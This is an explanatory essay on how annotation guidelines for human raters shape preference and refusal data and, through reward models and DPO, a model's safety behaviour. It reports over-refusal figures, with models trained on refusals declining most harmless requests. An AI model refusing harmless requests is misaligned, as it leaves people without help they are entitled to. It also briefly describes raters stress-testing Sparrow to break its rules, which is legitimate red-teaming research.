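# How annotation guidelines encode safety concepts in preference and refusal data

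## How written guidelines reach a trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the web, books and other sources. After this stage it will continue a fraudster's letter as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of the data for this second stage comes from human raters, who compare, score or write responses. They follow an annotation guideline, a document that specifies what to judge and by what standard. On safety topics, the guideline has to define what counts as harmful and how much risk of harm is acceptable in a useful answer.

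Raters' work is recorded as two overlapping kinds of data. Preference data show which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Refusal data are training examples that show a model declining a request, or that mark a refusal as the better or worse response. A comparison in which the rater preferred a refusal belongs to both. In the classic version of the process, the model never reads the guideline, so the guideline can affect the model only through these data.

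### One request, two responses

Suppose a user asks how to open a door lock without the key. Response A explains how to move the pins with a pick and a small wrench. Response B declines and suggests a locksmith. Both a burglar and someone locked out of their flat would want A.

Developers rarely publish the instructions they give raters for judging pairs of responses. As of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind them, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual public example is therefore an old paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors as raters, and includes parts of their instructions. Under those instructions, a harmless output should not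 cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", or damage property, the environment or important institutions. The examples include not promoting illegal activity.

For most tasks, the guidelines rank harmlessness and truthfulness above helpfulness. Raters should still prefer a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task is outside "high stakes" fields such as medicine or law. Response A is much more helpful, and locks are not on the list of high-stakes fields. The label therefore depends on whether a lock-picking lesson is only "slightly" less harmless than a refusal, which the rater must judge without further guidance.

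Those instructions applied to the final evaluation of the model. When the same project was collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness first, and under that instruction A easily wins. Changing the order of priorities can therefore reverse the label on the same pair. The team also tried asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

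Raters on the project ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, before the developers dropped ties. Each remaining pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, but as Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so both may be bad. "Better" can also combine two judgements that conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In its example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the fuller, better organised answer is more helpful but less harmless. With a single label, either the guideline must specify which judgement counts or the rater must decide.

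### Turning several labels into one

Many projects have more than one rater score each pair. For example, five raters might score the lock responses from −3 (the refusal is much better) to +3 (the explanation is much better), with no zero. If three give +1 and two give −3, the common ways of merging labels treat these scores very differently.

| Way of merging | What it does with the five scores | What the data record |
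|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts three raters for A, two for B | A is better |
| Averaging | Takes the mean, −0.6, and rounds it to −1 | B is slightly better |
| Adjudication | Sends the pair to an expert, who applies the guideline | The expert's answer |
| Full consensus | Keeps only pairs on which all raters agree | Nothing |

Real projects mix these methods. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built an open collection of more than 40,000 comparisons at the chip maker NVIDIA, with three to five raters for each. They kept the three scores closest to one another, removed the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart, then averaged and rounded. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the release but out of reward-model training. Applied to the lock example, this procedure keeps +1, +1 and +1. The two strong objections vanish as outliers, and the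 pair looks like a case of perfect agreement. (In practice the question might never have reached a rater, since the team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses beforehand.)

A more elaborate approach estimates how far to trust each rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has one true but unobserved answer, and infers that answer together with each rater's typical errors, such as a habit of choosing "tie". Because of this assumption, the method will tend to treat a rater with unusual but consistent views about harm as unreliable.

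### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high, because two raters who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they don't look closely.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each uses "harmful" 20% of the time, so labels handed out at random in those proportions would match in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

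$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two raters agreed on only ten of the 30 responses that at least one of them called harmful, and the 0.375 reflects this disagreement better than the 80% does. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models acted as raters. Their raw agreement on one label was 99.9%, against 50.1% expected by chance, and the same calculation gives the published 0.998.

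Agreement is much lower when people compare open-ended responses. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement on a two-way choice is about one half.

Merging raters' labels may also produce a high published kappa. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their data, using a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they credit the figure partly to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. They list 0.878 for an earlier collection, HelpSteer2-Preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found 0.389 using individual raters' labels on HelpSteer2 comparisons. These last two figures appear to describe the same collection, the first after filtering and the second before. Majority voting has a similar but milder effect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language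 models agreed more with the majority label of three people than with each person individually, by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha. Whether an agreement figure shows that raters share a concept of harm therefore depends partly on the stage at which the researchers computed it.

### From labels to behaviour

The next step replaces the raters with a reward model, a model trained on preference data to give each response a score. Developers usually take a language model and change its last layer so that it outputs one number. The score $r$ has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices:

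$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the lock explanation scores 1 point more than the refusal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert notes that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

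Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score). If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the label records A as the winner and 1.31 when it records B, so a label the model rated improbable changes the scores more. The formula can represent doubt because it predicts probabilities, but a merged label records only the winner. Unless the developers keep the vote shares as soft labels, a pair that A won by three votes to two is treated the same as one that A won by five to nil. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the usual practice as training on the majority label and filtering or downweighting disputed items, after which the score does not show whether people disagreed.

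*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared the choices the scores predicted with the choices people made. The scores followed the logistic curve closely for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly less closely when harmlessness comparisons were added. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training set 72.4% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other, and the choices of raters outside the training set 69.6% of the time.

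Finally the language model trains against the reward model, a stage known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It generates a response to a request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the brake. Without that brake the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well, in regions where the reward model had no data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels at all. So if raters favoured the lock explanation, the reward model extends their choice to questions about car doors and safes that no rater ever saw. It does the same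 with any misreading of "slightly".

### Written refusals and direct preference optimisation

A guideline can also reach the model through responses that raters write. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Training raises the probability of each word in the example, given the request and the words before it. If the example is a refusal, the model learns to produce that refusal. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes training on safe demonstrations first and then using a reward model specifically for safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that raters wrote responses to safety prompts under Meta's guidelines, with a separate guideline for the tone of refusals. Meta also added "borderline prompts", which resemble harmful requests but deserve a helpful answer, to limit over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests.

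The borderline examples are included because a written refusal alone does not show which requests a model should answer. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone as a diagnostic. Three refused more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two did so within thirty. Mixing in helpful answers restored some selectivity, and the chosen versions refused about 90 to 93% of harmful requests and 14 to 23% of harmless ones. A model also does not need many refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a refusal share of about 5% was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

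Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons but skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, reward minus distance, and solved for the best possible language model. In that solution the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same request, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a penalty that developers can apply to the language model directly:

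$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Here π is the probability a model gives to a response. With β at 0.5, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has an implied gap of 0.69, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.67. As before, the labels determine which responses training favors. If the guideline led raters to mark the locksmith refusal as rejected, DPO makes that refusal less likely without first training a separate reward model.

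Developers often chain the two methods. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuned open models to imitate refusals and harmless answers in many languages, then applied DPO to pairs sampled from the fine-tuned models. In one test of Olmo-3-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after imitation and to 2.9% after DPO. The model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after imitation, then fell to 19.8% after DPO. Language models had written and checked both kinds of request. When safety experts reviewed a sample, they endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so human raters may have wanted some of the refusals counted as over-refusals.

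### Whose standard the label records

The meaning of a label depends on what raters were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard set by the guideline, and departures from it count as mistakes. For example, a guideline might tell raters to treat an explanation of how a lock works as harmless unless the user mentions someone else's property. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own judgement, so their disagreements are treated as data. The instruction might simply be "Do you personally find this response harmful?"

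Disagreement between annotators means different things under prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Under a prescriptive guideline, a split vote means that someone misapplied the text or that the text has a gap, so the developers can correct the label or rewrite the rule. In a small experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. Under a descriptive guideline, a split vote may reflect the differences of opinion that the work is meant to record, or it may be a mistake. A low kappa shows at most that the task is subjective. Majority vote suits prescriptive work but defeats the purpose of descriptive work, because it discards minority views. Even prescriptive work requires some personal judgement, since no guideline covers every case, and OpenAI ends its instructions by telling raters to use their best judgement.

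Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, because the resulting data neither capture a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently. Much preference data about harm has this hybrid form. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which is a descriptive instruction. But the rater who held each conversation chose between the responses, and the developers discarded the weakest preferences and trained on the rest as binary labels of equal weight. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement is again one half. Without a written standard, nobody can tell whether either side was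 wrong in the other 37%.

A few more raters per item would not fully fix this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split among three raters could reflect a real disagreement about where to draw the line or one rater misreading the post. Keeping the individual labels at least lets researchers study the question later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this to courts, which issue binding rulings by majority but still record the dissent.

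Evidence is needed to answer three questions about how guidelines affect a trained model. Does the wording of a guideline change the labels, and does that change carry over to the trained model? Does it matter who the raters are if they all have the same instructions? When raters disagree, what should happen to the overruled label?

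## The case for one written standard applied by trained raters

A company that releases a chatbot has to answer for what the chatbot writes. Users, reporters and legislators take their complaints and questions to the company, not to the contractors who ranked the responses. Supporters of prescriptive annotation conclude that the company should decide what counts as harmful, write the decision down and train raters to apply it. In their view, a rater's own opinion of drugs or blasphemy should not affect the label.

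People can also correct a written rule by finding a case it handles badly and changing the text. If the standard exists only in the heads of forty raters, a developer who dislikes the results can do little except replace the raters.

There is a statistical argument too. Suppose the guideline clearly favours response A over response B, but raters misapply it at random in a share *e* of cases. Given enough labels, a reward model that follows the Bradley-Terry formula settles on this gap between the two scores:

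$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 5% errors the gap is 2.94, and with 30% errors it is 0.85. A still scores higher, but something irrelevant, such as a preference for longer answers, can easily outweigh a small gap. The developer also needs several times as many labels to detect the preference. But this argument covers only random errors. If every rater misreads a rule in the same way, the labels will be consistent but wrong.

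### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for raters evaluating InstructGPT define three words. A *helpful* output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not assuming that "football" means the American game. A *truthful* output contains accurate information and does not mislead. For example, if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she never did, not that the reason is unclear. A *harmless* output avoids physical, psychological and social harm, and contains no sexual or violent content unless the user asked for it.

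Because helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict, OpenAI added tie-breakers to its general ranking of the three. If two outputs are about equally helpful but harmful or untruthful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt an end user, and record a tie if they can't tell. For borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

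OpenAI also chose raters who already tended to agree with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates then wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6. Once work began, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that confused people, so the standard consisted of the written document and a growing set of rulings on particular cases.

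The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether other people would like the model's outputs. That group's agreement rate was 77.3%. This gives no sign that screening raised agreement, though the comparison was not designed to test that. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement rates between 70% and 80% may be typical when people compare open-ended text, whatever the guideline.

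OpenAI put helpfulness first in the training data, although its researchers wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". Teaching the model to refuse would have required decisions that they preferred to postpone. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. The model they trained usually did what users asked, even where harm could follow. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues call this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. One would expect such obedience from the training priority, but they did not train a second model with the opposite priority, so the cause is an inference.

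The InstructGPT researchers make a similar inference about hedging. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected they had caused this by instructing raters to reward humility about uncertain knowledge. They did not test this either, but they could suspect it only because they had written instructions to look back at.

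### Narrow rules in Sparrow

DeepMind tried splitting the broad concept of "harmless" into specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with 23 short rules. One rule forbids threatening statements, another forbids claiming to have feelings or opinions, and a third forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. The team drew on published classifications of harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. They wrote each rule to be understood on its own so that raters could learn new ones quickly.

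In the main safety task, a rater saw one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether the attempt had worked. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several possible replies. DeepMind trained one reward model on these choices and another on the rule judgements. The second model received the text of a rule and the conversation, and predicted whether Sparrow had broken that rule. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for replies that people would like and that were unlikely to break rules.

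The trained chatbot broke the targeted rule in 8% of these adversarial conversations, less often than the baseline models did. Unlike a guideline's wording, this figure measures behaviour, though it depends on how hard paid raters tried to make the chatbot break the rule in 2022. It also doesn't show how often the chatbot would break rules in ordinary use, where people seldom try to make it threaten them.

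DeepMind compared its narrow rules with one general rule against harmful statements. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot, trying to make it break a specific rule in half of them and the general rule in the other half. Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules, two people to each rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken *any* of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. The 95% intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, do not quite overlap. Raters targeting a specific rule were also better at getting the chatbot to break it. Few of those targeting the general rule thought to seek financial advice, although their instructions listed it.

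The team then trained two classifiers, one that took a rule as input and one that only predicted whether a conversation was unsafe. Each classifier's score was the probability that it would rank a random rule-breaking conversation above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier with rules scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69.

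The results suggest that a model learns more from a label when it is also given the rule the label refers to. People often have these results in mind when they argue more broadly that clear rules make for better training data. But both classifiers learned from the same labels, so the comparison can't show that more consistent labels are easier to learn from. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because DeepMind trained the two classifiers by different methods and tested them on only about 160 conversations.

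Training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attacks on its rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offer three explanations. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distress, and the chatbot often found web pages that supported a bad answer. Also, many of the raters who chose the best reply had never done the rule task, and may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke the rules. This third explanation matters most for the argument here, because it means the model learned from two groups of raters who were in effect working to different standards.

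### Separate scales for help and harm

Asking raters for more than a single verdict can also make a standard clearer. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) describes a dataset from Peking University in which 28 full-time raters, assisted by AI, labelled 265,000 pairs of questions and answers. They marked each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned unsafe ones to any of 19 categories of harm, from animal abuse to threats to national security. They also chose one of three severity levels, based largely on who has to deal with the consequences. The person affected can handle minor harm, moderate harm needs government or professional help, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response.

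Following *Safe RLHF*, the project collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for 166,800 comparisons, and it also collected single overall preferences. Separate judgements leave the developer to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness when training the model.

Ji and colleagues trained three small models on each kind of data and measured how often the trained version beat the original.

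| Starting model | More helpful: single label | More helpful: separate labels | More harmless: single label | More harmless: separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every row, though the first model's gain in harmlessness is negligible. But the training method also changed, from ordinary RLHF with single preferences to Safe RLHF with separate ones. Safe RLHF trains a second model to estimate harm and uses that estimate as a limit while raising the reward model's score. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage was due to how raters labeled the data.

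The same project shows that a model may not reliably learn the fine distinctions in written guidelines, such as those between grades of harm. A moderation model trained on the project's labels detected 94% of unsafe answers. When it also had to classify severity, it correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones.

The definitions may be part of the difficulty. Minor harm is defined as involving no breach of the law, yet the examples of minor cybercrime include small-scale extortion. "Economic crime" and "white-collar crime" overlap so much that the two labels have a correlation of 0.55. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories are harder to keep distinct, and that raters differed in how they used them. A supporter of written standards can fairly reply that outsiders found these faults by reading the text, and that allowing such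 scrutiny is the advantage of writing the standard down.

### China's draft standard

Good definitions are of little use if nobody checks how raters apply them. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft from China's market regulator and standards administration, covers how to organise annotation in more detail than any of the research papers. It applies to data for generative AI and would make prescriptive annotation a national procedure.

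Under the draft, a company that organises raters must write separate rules for functional data, which teach a model to do tasks, and for safety data. The safety rules must include worked examples of acceptable responses, and both sets of rules must include methods for finding labels that break them. Raters must complete training and pass an examination before they may work. They are re-examined periodically, and those who fail lose their qualification temporarily or permanently.

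Reviewers check the labels and send poor work back. When raters disagree, the reviewer passes the item to an arbitrator, who makes and records the final decision, so a majority of raters can't settle a dispute. The disagreement remains in the files, but the label doesn't show it. A supervisor does spot checks, and nobody may hold two of these roles on the same task.

The draft also specifies that safety annotation should make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning data. This may be a recommendation, because the English translation uses "should" here and "shall" in most of the other clauses. Safe and reasonable answers to sensitive questions count toward the 30% as well as refusals, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 5% share of refusals mentioned earlier. The drafters give no experiment to support the 30% or any other requirement.

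China issued the final version in April 2025. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the translation of the draft in October 2025, it had not seen a public copy of the final text. The examinations, arbitrators and 30% minimum are therefore known from the April 2024 draft, and it is unclear which of them are in the final version.

### How fine the distinctions become

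Commercial guides usually become public by accident. Surge AI, which supplies raters to AI developers including Google and OpenAI, left an 83-page guide open on the web (Inc., *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, 2025). In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Horwitz, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, 2025). According to the report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document was meant to define acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's products.

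| Guide | Subject | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Office break-ins | A general account, if the user asks how people do it | An answer to "how do I break into an office building?" |
| Surge AI | Guns | How manufacturers make them and how types compare | Instructions for a 3D-printed gun |
| Surge AI | Gay people | An inoffensive joke | An essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda |
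| Meta | Image of "kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one girl impaling another |
| Meta | Image of a man disembowelling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| Meta | False story about a royal's health | The story with a notice that it is untrue | The story without the notice |

The best argument for writing these exact lines down is that few people would arrive at them on their own. Without a written rule, some raters would refuse every question about burglary and others would answer them all. But a precise rule can be easy to get around. Surge's rule on break-ins depends partly on whether the user writes "how do I" or "how do people", so a burglar can rephrase the question to get an answer. Surge limits the harm by allowing only a high-level answer to the "how do people" version.

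OpenAI's current guides look different, at least in the parts that are public. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports on hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several responses. The summary may improve consistency, since reviewers who understand a request differently will often disagree about the responses too. One guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. The documents also show reviewers steering ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as a person. Reviewers must escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", which leaves the hardest cases to fewer people.

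A leaked guide is evidence of what a company wanted from its raters, not of what a model learned. Inc. and Reuters did not compare models trained with and without one of these guides. The purpose of the Surge guide is also in dispute. Inc. describes it as a training document for contract workers, while Surge told the magazine that it was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, a year before the article. Meta's document permitted romantic conversations with children, and other newspapers had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. These reports are consistent with the document having influenced the chatbots, but the chatbots might have done the same without it, for instance because they had learned from romantic fiction. Sparrow's rule against medical advice was ineffective, so the similar ban in Surge's guide doesn't establish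 that any model obeys it.

### Value choices inside the rules

Critics of a single standard object that it presents somebody's values as a technical specification. Under Peking University's national security category, for example, raters should treat private discussion of "reactionary topics" as minor harm and expressing support for overthrowing the government as moderate harm. An unauthorised protest of medium size counts as a moderate disruption of public order. According to CSET, safety in China's draft standard includes censoring content critical of Communist Party rule. Examinations and arbitrators would enforce such rules as efficiently as rules against fraud.

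The same problem occurs outside China. Surge told its workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this choice showed "techno-solutionist" thinking built into the model. There may be a more innocent explanation, since a user who predicts an AI takeover has not asked for anything dangerous. Either way, someone at Surge made the decision for every rater. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', because they wrote the instructions and ruled on unclear cases. They did not claim to be the right people for that role.

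Defenders of a written standard usually reply that descriptive annotation also contains values but hides them better. If raters follow their intuitions, the developer's choice of raters determines the result, and critics have no text to quote. Meta's document shows how outsiders can scrutinize written rules in ways they could hardly scrutinize contractors' unwritten intuitions. According to the document, legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta called them erroneous and removed them. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, then demanded every draft and final version, the names of those who approved them, and the company's refusal policies and guidelines for evaluators.

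But this episode also weakens the argument. Four groups of responsible people had apparently read the rule and let it stand. Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, complains that Meta revised it only after the press made it public. The company left unchanged other passages that Reuters had questioned, and would not release the new version. So a written standard allows correction, but in this case the correction came from people who were never supposed to see it. The programmer Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and asked AI companies for more openness. Companies can provide it if they wish. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that OpenAI had published guidelines for how ChatGPT handles sensitive subjects within about three months of the chatbot's release. Accountability is a much stronger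 argument for published standards than for confidential ones.

### Cases that no rule covers

When raters tried to make DeepMind's model break the general rule against harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations (about 3%) contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. All of these harms involved dangerous information or misinformation. A different set of rules would give a different share, and DeepMind had not tried to make its own set complete. Ji and colleagues also accept that their 19 categories may not cover every harm.

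Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to catch harms that the specific rules miss, then writing new specific rules for those harms. This would probably work, but it has two drawbacks. Raters agree less about the general rule, so the labels on new kinds of harm will be the least reliable, and every new specific rule makes the guideline longer. DeepMind limited raters to five rules per conversation when they re-labelled its data, to avoid fatigue. How well people apply a document of 83 or 200 pages is an open question, and Surge seems to have expected trouble. Its raters were supposed to follow the rules instead of their own judgement, but it also told them that if they marked something as unsafe and personally thought it was fine, they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it", so they still had to use their own judgement to check whether they had understood the rules.

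Rules that apply to one response at a time cannot catch some harms. A chatbot that never writes that women make poor scientists can still rarely mention a woman when users ask about famous scientists. DeepMind found that reinforcement learning made Sparrow follow its rules better but also increased its reliance on stereotypes in some tests, most clearly on questions that did not give enough information to answer them. Raters could not have caught this by judging single conversations, so developers have to measure it across many, whichever view of annotation they take.

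### Raters who take shortcuts

A standard also fails if raters don't apply it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Contractors are forbidden to use AI to do the work, and several have lost their jobs for it. One said people do it "all the time", and another admitted using AI for "a little boost". A third, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

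The formula at the start of this argument gives a rough estimate of the damage. If raters normally follow the guideline in 90% of comparisons, the gap between the better and the worse response is 2.20. It shrinks to 1.82 if one rater in ten begins choosing at random, and to 1.45 if that rater always picks the worse response. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly in both cases, so a few saboteurs among hundreds of raters achieve little if their work is spread thinly. They could do more harm on a rare topic that only a handful of people label.

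Raters who consult a chatbot are a different problem, because their errors don't cancel out. Their labels reflect how the chatbot classifies harm, which may be based on another company's guideline or an older version of the same one. If many raters use the same chatbot, inter-rater agreement will rise even though the written standard has less influence on the labels, so a high kappa would be a symptom of the problem.

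Companies reply that they can police this. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. On OpenAI's projects, a second layer of contractors reviews the work of the first. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and tell them to look at the overall pattern of someone's work, including signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help cheats avoid detection. The policy is understandable, but an honest rater whose punctuation raises suspicion gets no explanation to contest.

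Checking labels against each other would be fairer, but it requires several labels per item. Because of the cost, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. A developer that wants a written standard to produce consistent labels has to pay for duplicate labels, reviewers and arbitrators as well as the document.

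## The case for keeping raters' disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that a developer who collects several labels per item should keep the differing labels and model them instead of reducing them to one. The argument is strongest for harms that most people don't notice. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites interviews with people who labelled aggression in gang-related tweets. Raters from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and often judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Such raters are scarce on the platforms where developers recruit, so a majority vote will usually override their judgments.

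Suppose one rater in twenty recognises a coded threat and the rest see an ordinary message. With three raters, there is a 14% chance that at least one flags it, but only a 0.7% chance that a majority does. With five raters, those chances are 23% and 0.1%. Hiring more raters therefore makes the majority label less likely to be correct, and the label doesn't record that anyone disagreed.

Majority vote can also produce contradictory labels. If two posts contain the same insult but different panels judge them, one panel may find the insult hateful and the other may not. A model then has to learn from inconsistent labels, even if every rater was consistent.

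### Anthropic's crowd and PRISM's participants

Asking raters for their personal judgements is not enough to preserve different viewpoints. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic relied on raters' intuitions about harm and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking. But about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic decided whom to keep mainly by the quality and variety of their conversations. Of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 19 were White, one was Black and none was over 54. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether the one Black rater saw harms that the others missed.

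In Anthropic's harmlessness task, raters tried to make the model misbehave and chose the *more* harmful of two responses. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its regular raters in a chat channel and suggested that they treat factual errors about vital information as harmful. Occasional raters did not get this advice, so the two groups may have used different definitions of harm.

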